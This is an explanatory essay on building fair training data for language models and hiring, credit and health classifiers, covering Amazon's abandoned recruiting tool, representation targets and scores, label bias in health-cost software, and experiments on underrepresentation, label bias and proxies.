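# Building fair training data for language models where no equitable data exist

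## The problem, its terms and a recruiting tool that was abandoned

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of human writing, much of it from the web, and the models absorb the stereotypes in that writing along with its grammar and facts. They also do badly on whatever the writing leaves out. One remedy is curation, which means deliberately choosing, removing, rewriting, adding and documenting training data. Curation is difficult where nobody has recorded the data that would make a model fair, often because the fair conditions those data would describe do not yet exist. A developer then has to create the data, find a substitute or leave the model unbuilt. An early and much-discussed case is a hiring tool that Amazon, the American online retailer, abandoned in the 2010s.

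### Amazon's recruiting tool

From 2014, a team at Amazon in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models then picked out patterns in the CVs Amazon had received over ten years, most of which came from men.

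By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a comment for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argued that this was almost inevitable, because software that looks for applicants who resemble earlier ones will reproduce the existing workforce. She presumed that few of Amazon's engineers had attended the two colleges.

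Amazon edited the programs to ignore these particular terms, but Dastin's sources said this was no guarantee against other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. According to one source, the models favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", which was a likely route to further discrimination. Such verbs are proxies, features that indirectly reveal group membership, and there is no short list of proxies to delete. *The Resume Paradox* (2023), a comparison of men's and women's CVs across millions of US workers, attributes the tool's behaviour to stark differences between candidates that the software detected.

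Today's models leave the same kind of trace. In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, researchers had six language models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81% accuracy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

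Amazon's reasons for stopping are less clear than some retellings suggest. Dastin reports that the company had disbanded the team by early 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project, and that gender bias was only part of the trouble. Poor data also led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with nearly random results. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the narrower reason that the team had too little data on successful female applicants to correct the model and found no way to make a fairer dataset. The survey cites Dastin for this, but his article does not mention anyone looking for better data and failing to find them.

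Still, the inference is reasonable. To learn whether a woman whom Amazon turned down in 2009 would have made a good engineer there, the team would have needed a record of work she never did, and no such record exists. CVs of women from other companies would have added vocabulary to the dataset but not the missing outcomes. However, the near-random recommendations suggest that the tool might well have failed even with as many women as men in its data, so it is a poor example of an otherwise sound product that failed only because data were missing.

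It is also uncertain whether the tool kept anyone from getting a job. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The company kept a much reduced version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and a new team in Edinburgh was to try automated screening again, with a focus on diversity. Amazon still wants to automate hiring. CGTN (2026) reported that in April 2026 it launched Connect Talent, which helps other companies screen applicants and can interview them without human intervention.

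The abandoned tool was a classifier, not a modern language model. It scored CVs and did not generate text. Its makers knew from the start which decision their data had to inform. The developer of a general-purpose language model, by contrast, usually gathers text before anyone has decided what the model will do. Weidinger and colleagues point out that at that stage it is hard even to identify the communities the model will affect.

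### How a language model acquires bias

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts a very large body of text, the corpus, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a widely read critique of ever larger models, defines a language model by this task of string prediction. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token, and it repeats this across the corpus. This lowers the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token.

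A small invented example shows what follows from that. Suppose that in the corpus the words "the nurse said that" lead to "she" nine times in ten and to "he" once. If the model gives "she" the probability *p* and "he" the rest, its average loss at this point is

−0.9 log *p* − 0.1 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at exactly *p* = 0.9. With natural logarithms the loss there is about 0.33. A model that split the odds evenly would have a loss of 0.69, and training would push it away from the even split. Nothing in the formula separates a regularity of English grammar from a regularity in who has gone into nursing. This is why Weidinger and colleagues expect models to reproduce stereotypes by default: a model can do very well at its training task and badly by any social measure, because the task is to mirror the text.

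The output can be more lopsided than the text. If the software that runs the model always picks the most likely next word, the nurse in the example is always "she", and the one in ten who is a man never appears. Weidinger and colleagues suggest this is one reason models leave out people who don't fit the most common pattern. They also describe bias amplification, in which a model overrepresents small biases in its training data. They cite a real association from tests of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases when completing analogies.

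Gaps in the text cause harm in a different way. A group that rarely appears in the corpus adds very little to the average loss, so a model can remain poor at handling the group's language or circumstances with almost no penalty. Bender and colleagues describe who is scarce in web text. The developers of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, gathered its training data by following links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors have found that between 8.8% and 15% are women or girls. People who do write online can still be missed. Some older adults write about age discrimination on their own blogs, but a program that collects pages by following links is less likely to find a blog that few other sites link to. Collecting more text in the same way mostly adds more from the people already represented.

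Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and learning from ratings that people or other programs give to the model's answers. Post-training can hide biases the model learned in pretraining, and perhaps overcorrect them. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed application materials to imply that candidates belonged to different groups, and asked models to rate the candidates' suitability. The models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The researchers suspect that post-training meant to correct bias is responsible, but they could not establish this.

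### Data bias, model bias and kinds of harm

That result is a good reason to distinguish data bias from model bias. Data bias is a property of a dataset that can make a model treat or serve groups differently. Model bias is a systematic difference in how a trained model portrays, treats or serves groups. A developer can measure data bias without running a model, and an outsider can measure model bias without seeing the training data, but neither measurement is enough to determine the other.

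Weidinger and colleagues trace data bias to two sources. Text and records from an unequal society contain its inequality, however complete they are, and some communities are better recorded than others. Amazon's CVs plausibly had both problems, because few came from women and the decisions they reflected came from an industry dominated by men. The two problems need different repairs, since adding women's CVs would help with the shortage but would not correct past decisions that were unfair.

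Averaging can also hide model bias. In the PNAS study, the gap between male and female candidates' screening scores was near zero when averaged across all occupations, but there were gaps within occupations. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the study, Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, explains that the models marked women down in occupations with few women and men down in occupations with few men, so the two effects cancelled out. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same pattern when they switched only the name and stated gender on more than 14,000 artificial CVs modelled on the Mexican labour market. Female truck drivers scored higher when the CV presented them as men, and male nurses scored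 higher when it presented them as women.

Model bias causes two broad kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a model stereotypes, demeans or misdescribes a group. Allocational harm occurs when decisions give a group less than its fair share of something that matters, such as jobs, credit or medical care. A model can show one without the other. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the profiles of 24 simulated young Italian candidates and asked it to suggest occupations. They found no significant difference between the job titles suggested for men and women, but the adjectives did differ, with emotional ones for the women and strategic ones for the men. With 24 profiles, though, the study could detect only a large difference in job titles.

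How a model portrays someone can affect a later decision, since an employer's software may score a CV that another model wrote. In the PNAS study, Carrasco Farré puts the difference in score at only about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. But a shortlist has a cut-off, and in occupations where fewer than one worker in ten is a woman, a female candidate's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. Telling the models to be neutral changed very little, and telling them to favour women moved scores by more than 20%, a far larger distortion than the one it was supposed to fix. Such instructions are easy to give, and if they worked reliably there would be much less reason to change the data.

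### When the fair data do not exist

Weidinger and colleagues discussed the lack of equitable data in December 2021, in one paragraph of a long catalogue of risks. They write that curating training data can help to make models fairer. But better datasets take dedicated work and perhaps new tools, and the corpora are so large that curating them may require partly automated methods. It is also unsettled what would count as a truly fair dataset, a question they leave to research in ethics and law. The most drastic response they list is "not building models in domains where such data does not exist", with the Amazon project as the example.

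They present that last option, declining to build, as respectable but give no conditions for it. The paragraph doesn't cover how hard a developer should look for data before concluding that none exist, how much unfairness is too much, or what to do when people would be worse off without the model.

Earlier the same year, Bender and colleagues had offered something closer to a rule. They recommended that developers budget for curation and documentation at the start of a project and make the dataset no larger than they can document within that budget. The alternative is what they call documentation debt, where the dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, nobody can work out which properties of the data to correct.

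Bender and colleagues would limit a dataset to the size that can be documented, which is a severe rule. GPT-3's training text came to 570 gigabytes. At six bytes a word, that is roughly 95 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need some 700 years to get through it. Weidinger and colleagues accept corpora of that size and hope for tools that can handle them. For pretraining, the rule would probably have excluded most of the large models now in use, but it is much easier to follow for the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning. Documentation does not supply missing data in either case. A thorough description of Amazon's CVs would have shown how few came from women without increasing the number.

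A developer faces these decisions in a rough order. The first is what the dataset should contain, because "too few women" means nothing without a target. The developer can then compare the existing data with that target and check for label bias, where the recorded outcome is distorted for some groups. Harmful or lopsided text can be filtered or rewritten. Data that nobody recorded must be newly collected or generated by a model, though Weidinger and colleagues considered it uncertain how useful such synthetic data would be for this purpose. The developer next tests the finished model, because its bias may differ from that of its data. The decision whether to build at all comes last in this order only because every earlier step produces evidence for it. Bender and colleagues want developers to ask before development whether a planned system fits their goals and the values of the people it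 affects. If a team can already see that no one holds the outcomes its tool would have to learn from, it can drop the project then instead of after two years of work.

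## Deciding what a fair dataset should contain

A team that goes ahead has to decide what the finished dataset should contain before anyone collects or deletes text. Even choices that seem minor, such as which words count as a mention of an old person, can change which groups are found to be short of data. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, made most of these choices to measure bias in the Small Heap, a sample of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and English Wikipedia that resembles GPT-3's training data. They published their counts, so anyone can redo the calculations with a different target.

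### Which groups, and whose writing

Görge and colleagues counted words that name a group directly, such as "he" or "Buddhist", and left out personal names and words that are only associated with a group. They recognise non-binary genders but used only female and male word lists, for practicality and for comparison with earlier work. The method therefore has no count or target for non-binary people, and its scores cannot show that they are missing.

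Age was harder. The lists for young and old people had 83 and 81 words, but the list for middle-aged people had only 19, because a word like "parent" fits adults of almost any age. The Small Heap has 42,281 mentions of the young and 6,977 of the middle-aged. These counts probably understate how often writers discuss middle-aged people, since writers tend to mention someone's age when it is unusual or relevant. A middle-aged teacher is usually just "a teacher". To close the gap, a curator would have to add many phrases like "the middle-aged teacher", which hardly anyone writes.

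Counting one attribute at a time can also hide underrepresented combinations. Half the people in a corpus could be women and a fifth could be Muslim, yet almost none might be Muslim women. But two genders, three age groups and five religions make 30 combinations, and the Small Heap has only 377 mentions of Buddhism to divide among the six that include it. A team can realistically set targets for a few combinations that matter to its product, and it should say which ones it has left out.

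All these counts measure text about a group, but a corpus can have plenty of text about a group and little written by its members, or the reverse. Half of Wikipedia's biographies could be about women even if most of its contributors were still men. Text about a group is the natural place to look when the worry is that a model will stereotype the group. But more descriptions by outsiders will not help much if the model fails to understand how members of the group write or what they ask about.

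Targets for authorship are harder to check because web pages rarely record the writer's gender or religion, and guessing these from writing style would mean relying on stereotypes. A team that wants text by a particular group usually has to collect it from people who state their own gender or religion.

### Measuring the distance from a target

Once a team has its groups and its targets, it can put a number on the mismatch. The Demographic Representation score, which Görge and colleagues adapted from a test of language models' output, is

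DR = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *tᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* is group *i*'s actual share of the mentions and *tᵢ* is its target share. A score of 0 means that every group is on target. The half is there because each mention too many for one group is also a mention too few for another, and the sum counts it twice. The score is thus the fraction of all mentions that would have to change hands to meet the target.

The Small Heap has 235,461 female mentions (28.4%) and 592,243 male ones (71.6%). If the target is one half each, both shares are off by about 0.216, so half the sum of the two gaps is also 0.216. A curator would have to change 178,391 male mentions to female ones to bring that figure to zero.

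For religion, Görge and colleagues chose Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism, which they describe as the five most widespread religions by membership. Judaism is not among the five largest, since Sikhs outnumber Jews. With a target of one fifth for each religion, the score is 0.409, and only Christianity exceeds its target.

Görge and colleagues chose equal targets but note that a user could substitute population shares. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) puts Christians at 28.8% of the world's population in 2020, Muslims at 25.6%, Hindus at 14.9%, Buddhists at 4.1% and Jews at 0.2%. These shares total 73.6%. The five lists don't cover the remaining people, most of whom have no religion, so each share must be divided by 0.736 for the targets to add up to 100%.

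| Religion | Mentions | Actual share | Equal target | Population target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | 377 | 1.4% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Christianity | 16,725 | 60.9% | 20% | 39.1% |
| Hinduism | 724 | 2.6% | 20% | 20.2% |
| Islam | 5,416 | 19.7% | 20% | 34.8% |
| Judaism | 4,227 | 15.4% | 20% | 0.3% |
| **DR** | | | **0.409** | **0.369** |

The score falls by only a tenth, but the results for individual religions change a great deal. Islam is almost exactly on target by the equal standard and 15 points short by the population standard. Judaism goes from slightly too rare to more than fifty times too common, so a curator using the equal standard would add text about Jews, while one using the population standard would delete most of it. The two scores alone would suggest that the choice of target hardly matters, which supports Görge and colleagues' recommendation to read the score alongside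 the group counts.

Scores for different attributes are not directly comparable either, because the highest possible score is 1 minus the smallest target, which is 0.5 for two equal groups and 0.8 for five. Görge and colleagues give the upper limit as 1 divided by the number of groups. This is correct for two groups, but for five it would be 0.2, and their religion score is twice that.

Neither population shares nor equal shares are right for every purpose. Population shares would leave about 75 mentions of Judaism in a sample of this size, which is very little for a model to learn from. Equal shares would raise Buddhism from 377 mentions to almost 5,500, far more than English-language writers produce unprompted. Population shares also depend on whether the population is the world, the country where a product is sold, or the product's users.

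A team could instead aim for equal model performance and accept whatever mixture of text achieves it. This is closer to what people who rely on a product care about. However, the team can't work out the right mixture from population figures, because some groups' language and circumstances take more text to learn than others'. It has to start with provisional shares, train a model, test it and revise the shares. It also can't assume that balanced data will produce equal performance. When Görge and colleagues fine-tuned models on their corrected text, the models did not consistently score better on tests of bias. A performance target also needs a minimum standard, or a team could meet it by making the model worse for the groups it already serves well.

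Finally, the score does not measure what the text says about anyone. If a corpus has as many nurses as engineers, and nine in ten nurses are "she" while nine in ten engineers are "he", its gender score is a perfect 0.

### Whether to trust the records

The examples of nurses and engineers raise a harder question about whether the dataset should match the world as people have recorded it or as it ought to be. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) helps explain this choice by separating the qualities a decision-maker would like to know, called the construct space, from the measurements actually available, called the observed space. For example, an employer may want to know how well an applicant understands the job but see years of experience instead, while a college interested in an applicant's determination sees answers to a questionnaire.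 Nobody can observe the construct space, so every claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about it.

One assumption is that "what you see is what you get": the records reflect people accurately. In mathematical terms, the distance between any two people in the records differs from the true distance between them by no more than some small number ε. Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are truly similar. If the assumption holds, a decision-maker can achieve this by treating people with similar records similarly. (Even then there is trouble with yes-or-no decisions, because somewhere two nearly identical applicants will fall on opposite sides of the line.)

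The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of the quality that matters, so any large gap in the records comes from the way people made them. Treating similar records similarly would then carry the distortion into the decisions, so the remedy is to make sure the groups receive similar decisions overall. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading, in which the groups may really differ at the time of the decision, but the decision-maker should disregard the difference because it comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The two readings share the same mathematics but have very different justifications, so a team that adopts this assumption should say which one it means.

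Equalising decisions between groups when the records are accurate means rejecting some people in favour of less qualified ones. But treating distorted records as accurate penalises people for the distortion.

More data of the same kind cannot settle which assumption is correct. Suppose that reviewers gave men's CVs an average of half a star more than women's. The gap in the records is the sum of two unknowns:

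recorded gap = true gap + gap added by the recording.

A half-star gap between men's and women's ratings could be a true difference that fair reviewers noticed, the result of reviewers marking women down when there was no true difference, or any mixture of the two. Ratings of another million CVs by the same reviewers would measure the gap very precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each cause. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about reoffending. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crime, arrest records overstate that group's reoffending, and the true rate usually can't be measured.

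Evidence from outside the dataset can still make one assumption more likely than the other. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African-American candidates, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. But it is easier to detect a distortion than to measure it, and the records may exaggerate a difference that is real. This seems likely in many cases, and neither assumption describes it.

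The framework covers decisions about individuals, so it needs some adapting to a text corpus. Suppose, with invented figures, that women hold 20% of engineering jobs but make up 10% of the engineers in a corpus. A curator who trusts the text leaves the 10% unchanged. Raising it to 20% corrects an error that the curator can detect from employment statistics. Raising it to 50% rests on a judgement that women's small share of the profession reflects unequal chances and that the model should not reproduce it.

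That last step may leave the trained model wrong about how many engineers are women. This error may be acceptable in a tool that writes stories or suggests careers, but not in one that answers questions about the labour market. A general-purpose model does all of these things, so no single share of women among the engineers in its training data suits every use. One compromise would be to keep factual text accurate and balance only fiction and made-up examples.

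### Changing a person's race on paper

Both assumptions treat group membership as a label separable from the rest of a person's record. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is a mistake for race. She criticizes the usual definition of discrimination in law and social science, under which someone suffers discrimination if changing only their race would have changed the outcome. Researchers test for this by sending employers matching CVs under different names. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, applicants with stereotypically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with stereotypically Black names.

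Her argument starts from the widely held view that race is a social construction. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and the housing market made certain physical features into marks of status. Race consists of the resulting social relations and meanings, which people recognise by skin colour. It also shapes where a person grows up, which schools are open to them and how others interpret their behaviour. Asking what would have happened if the same person had been white, with everything else unchanged, therefore doesn't describe any particular person. She compares this to isolating the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay, where removing history, institutions, language and culture would leave nothing to test.

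Kohler-Hausmann denies that the CV experiments isolate race as a cause. She still thinks they are good evidence of discrimination, because most people share a moral conviction that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. She would replace the usual definition of discrimination with an account of what makes up a racial category in a given society and a moral theory of fair treatment in light of that account, though she leaves both for others to supply.

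The best reply comes from Weinberger (2023), who points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that the experimenters change a signal of race, not race itself. They give the CV a name the applicant would plausibly have had if white, and the employer reacts to what the name conveys. He compares this to the art market, where a dealer could list an original as a forgery and watch the bids, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. That test works even though the value of authenticity is also a social construction. Weinberger also thinks the law needs such tests, because it generally lets employers reject people they simply dislike, and courts must be able to distinguish this from rejecting someone for their race.

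He acknowledges that the method has limits. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one and wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, since people read a man's smile differently, but they also read a man's tone of voice and jokes differently. If there is no end to the list of things to adjust, the question of what gender alone changed no longer has a clear meaning.

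*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) also disputes that such tests isolate the perception of race. A prosecutor who learns that a suspect is Black may at the same moment form beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record. A researcher who holds income and criminal record fixed has decided that they are not part of what the prosecutor perceives as race, or that reacting to them would not be unfair, and should defend that decision openly. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal way to express that decision. It treats race as a summary of many lower-level features, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet, so changing a person's race in the model means changing some of those features. This removes the logical difficulty, but someone still has to choose the features,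 and that choice is partly moral.

These writers disagree less than it first appears. They all accept that well-designed tests can provide evidence of discrimination and that facts alone don't determine what the tester should vary.

Curators face the same choice whenever they balance text by swapping words for one group with words for another. Görge and colleagues give the example "The engineer said she would review the code", where "he" works just as well because the pronoun, like the name on a CV, can be changed without affecting the rest of the text. They found natural swaps much harder for age and religion, because writers seldom mention either unless it is relevant to the subject. Race is often like this too. For example, a sentence might describe a Black family whom a bank refused a mortgage in 1950s Chicago because of where they lived. Changing "Black" to "white" would produce false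 history, and a corpus full of such sentences would teach a model that segregation affected everyone alike. Under a workable rule based on Weinberger's limit, curators would swap words where a short, complete list of them carries the group's identity, and otherwise look for real text about the group or by its members.

### Putting the choices in writing

The main reason to write these decisions down is that they are easy to make by accident. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes several existing formats. Datasheets for Datasets has more than fifty questions on topics such as a dataset's purpose, composition and upkeep. Data statements, designed for language data, cover the language variety and the speakers' demographics. Dataset Nutrition Labels add statistics, including how variables occur together. Developers normally fill these in for an existing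 dataset, but they can also use the headings to plan a new one.

A specification should first state what the model is for, since most of the other decisions depend on it. It should list the groups covered, note who is left out, and state whether the targets apply to text about a group or text by it. Each target needs a number, a source, a date and an acceptable margin of error. The team should also state whether it considers the existing records accurate, on what evidence, and which features it will change when it swaps one group for another. For religion in the Small Heap, part of the entry might read: "Five religions, counted by word list; people without a religion not counted; equal targets, because the model should be able to discuss each religion competently; 2020 world shares reported for comparison."

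Documentation only helps if people read it. Fabris and colleagues found that many fairness studies had used German Credit, a popular set of loan records, to compare men with women, although existing documentation showed that no one can reliably determine an applicant's sex from the data.

A specification will not make people agree, either. Two careful teams can read the same evidence and differ over whether a gap in the records is real, whether a small religion deserves as much space as a large one, or whether a person's neighbourhood is part of their race or a separate fact about them. Members of the groups concerned will also disagree among themselves. But a team can work out the consequences of each position and see where they coincide. In the Small Heap, Hinduism is about 17 points short by either target and Buddhism is short by both, so the team could start looking for that text without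 settling the argument. Judaism is short by one target and over by the other, so someone with the authority to choose between them will have to do so and sign the decision.

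## Finding out what is wrong with the data that exist

The data a team already has will usually fall short of the specification, which states what the dataset should contain. Four faults can make the trained model unfair. The data may include too few examples of a group. The labels, which are the recorded answers a model learns to reproduce, may be distorted for that group. Other features may act as proxies for group membership. The data may also lack the outcome the model should predict, because nobody recorded it. These faults need different fixes, and the wrong fix can make things worse.

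### Checking for each fault

It makes sense to look for missing outcomes first, since no other repair helps if the outcomes are missing. The team writes down what the model should predict, then lists the people for whom the correct answer is unknown and why. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid their loans but not whether the people it turned away would have, just as Amazon had no record of how the women it rejected would have performed. No calculation on the existing records can fill that gap. The bank would have to lend to some people it normally refuses, find another measure to use in place of repayment, or do without the model.

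The team checks the labels by finding out who or what produced them and comparing them with a second measure of the same thing. For example, if women get lower ratings from their managers than men with the same sales figures, either the ratings or the sales figures must be a distorted measure of job performance. The team then needs a better label before it collects more staff records.

A team can easily spot a shortage of examples by comparing the group's count with its target, but the count doesn't show whether the shortage harms the model. To find out, the team trains the model on larger and larger samples and measures its error on the group each time. If the error is still falling when the data run out, collecting more should help.

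A team can check for proxies for group membership by hiding the column that records it and training a second model to predict it from the remaining columns. If the predictions are accurate, deleting the column will not stop the main model from treating the groups differently. The team can then remove the features that best predict membership, though this may also remove useful information.

### Health spending in place of illness

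The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

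At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the software did not use race. The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the software to predict, which was how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The manufacturer had made the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

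The software's bias became visible only because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results, as well as spending, to compare with the scores. The software looked fair when tested against spending alone, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so the software predicted spending about equally well for both.

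The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the same records, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients ranked in the top 3% were Black. The figure was 21.0% for avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

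The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. At equal scores, Black patients originally had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without additional patients or a change to the training method.

The study is better known for estimating that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure from a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded in the year the software was meant to predict. A real model has to predict those illnesses, so the 26.7% is a better indication of what changing the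 label can achieve.

Even the count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label. A patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses, so the records may understate how ill some Black patients were. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. These measurements depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do, although patients still have to come in for them.

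### Whether more examples would help

For a shortage of examples, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that relates a group's error to the amount of training data:

error ≈ σ²/*m*ᵃ + τ²/*n*ᵇ + δ,

where *m* is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups together.

The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce. σ² sets its size and *a* sets how fast it shrinks. If *a* is ½, four times as many examples halve it. The second term is error that examples from any group can reduce, since a model learns some of what it needs for one group from the others. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however many examples the team adds. The formula applies only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 examples in the datasets the researchers tried.

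To estimate the values, a team trains the same kind of model many times on samples of different sizes and mixtures, measures the group's error each time, and finds the curve that fits best. Here is an invented example in which other groups' data make no difference:

error = 0.6/√*m* + 0.08.

With 100 examples the error is 14%, with 400 it is 11%, and with 10,000 it is 8.6%. Adding more examples never brings it below 8%. A team with 100 examples should probably collect more, while a team with 10,000 can gain at most 0.6 percentage points and should look for what keeps the error from falling further. The features may leave out something important about this group, the model may be too simple, or the outcome may be partly random.

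The fitted curves differed greatly between datasets. In a photograph-sorting task with animals and vehicles as the groups, *a* was 0.47 for animals, so 100 times as many animal pictures would shrink the first term by almost 90%. For women in Adult, a set of American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, *a* was 0.018, so 100 times as many records of women would shrink the term by only 8%. A term that shrinks so slowly is almost impossible to distinguish from a fixed floor, so the estimates for women were uncertain.

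Extra data can also make a model worse, which the formula doesn't account for. In a collection of skin photographs, one large study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of that study's images were benign. When Rolf and colleagues left the study out, the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one (its AUC) rose from 0.890 to 0.905 on patients from the other studies.

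A learning curve like this cannot reveal biased labels. The team measures error against the recorded answers, so if the training and test records share a distortion, the team will count distorted answers as correct. If managers gave every woman one star less than her work deserved, a model that learned to subtract the star would have almost no error for women, and its learning curve would look excellent. Random mistakes in the labels, unlike the health software's predictable distortion, raise the lowest error a model can reach, because no model can predict them.

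### Damaging datasets on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the faults by introducing them into the training data of seven datasets popular in fairness research, leaving the test data unchanged. To create a shortage, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's examples. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative ones, for instance by recording high-earning women as low earners.

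The main measure was the equal opportunity gap. Among people whose true label is positive, this is the share the model correctly identifies in the advantaged group minus the share it correctly identifies in the disadvantaged group. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. The last column shows how well a model could predict a person's group from the other features, which indicates how strongly those features act as proxies for the group. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

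| What the model predicts, and the groups | Original gap | 80% of group removed | All of group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Local violent crime, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
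| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Disease in chest X-rays, by gender | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin tumours, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing four fifths of a group's examples barely changed the gap in any of the cases. Removing all of them produced a statistically significant increase only for income by gender and for the X-rays. Label bias had a much larger effect. Mislabeling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data.

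Label bias was worst where proxies were strong. If a model can tell from other features who is a woman, it can learn that women's labels are lower and reduce its predictions for women alone. If it can't distinguish the groups, the flipped labels pull down its predictions for everyone, and the gap between the groups grows less. The strength of the proxies also indicates whether removing them is worthwhile. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the feature most closely tied to marital status from the income data, the gap shrank considerably, but the equivalent deletion from the employment data had almost no effect.

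They also report that when a fifth of the labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The average gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight tests, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs only for marital status. The result is therefore a reason to check labels before adding data, but only weak evidence for excluding any group.

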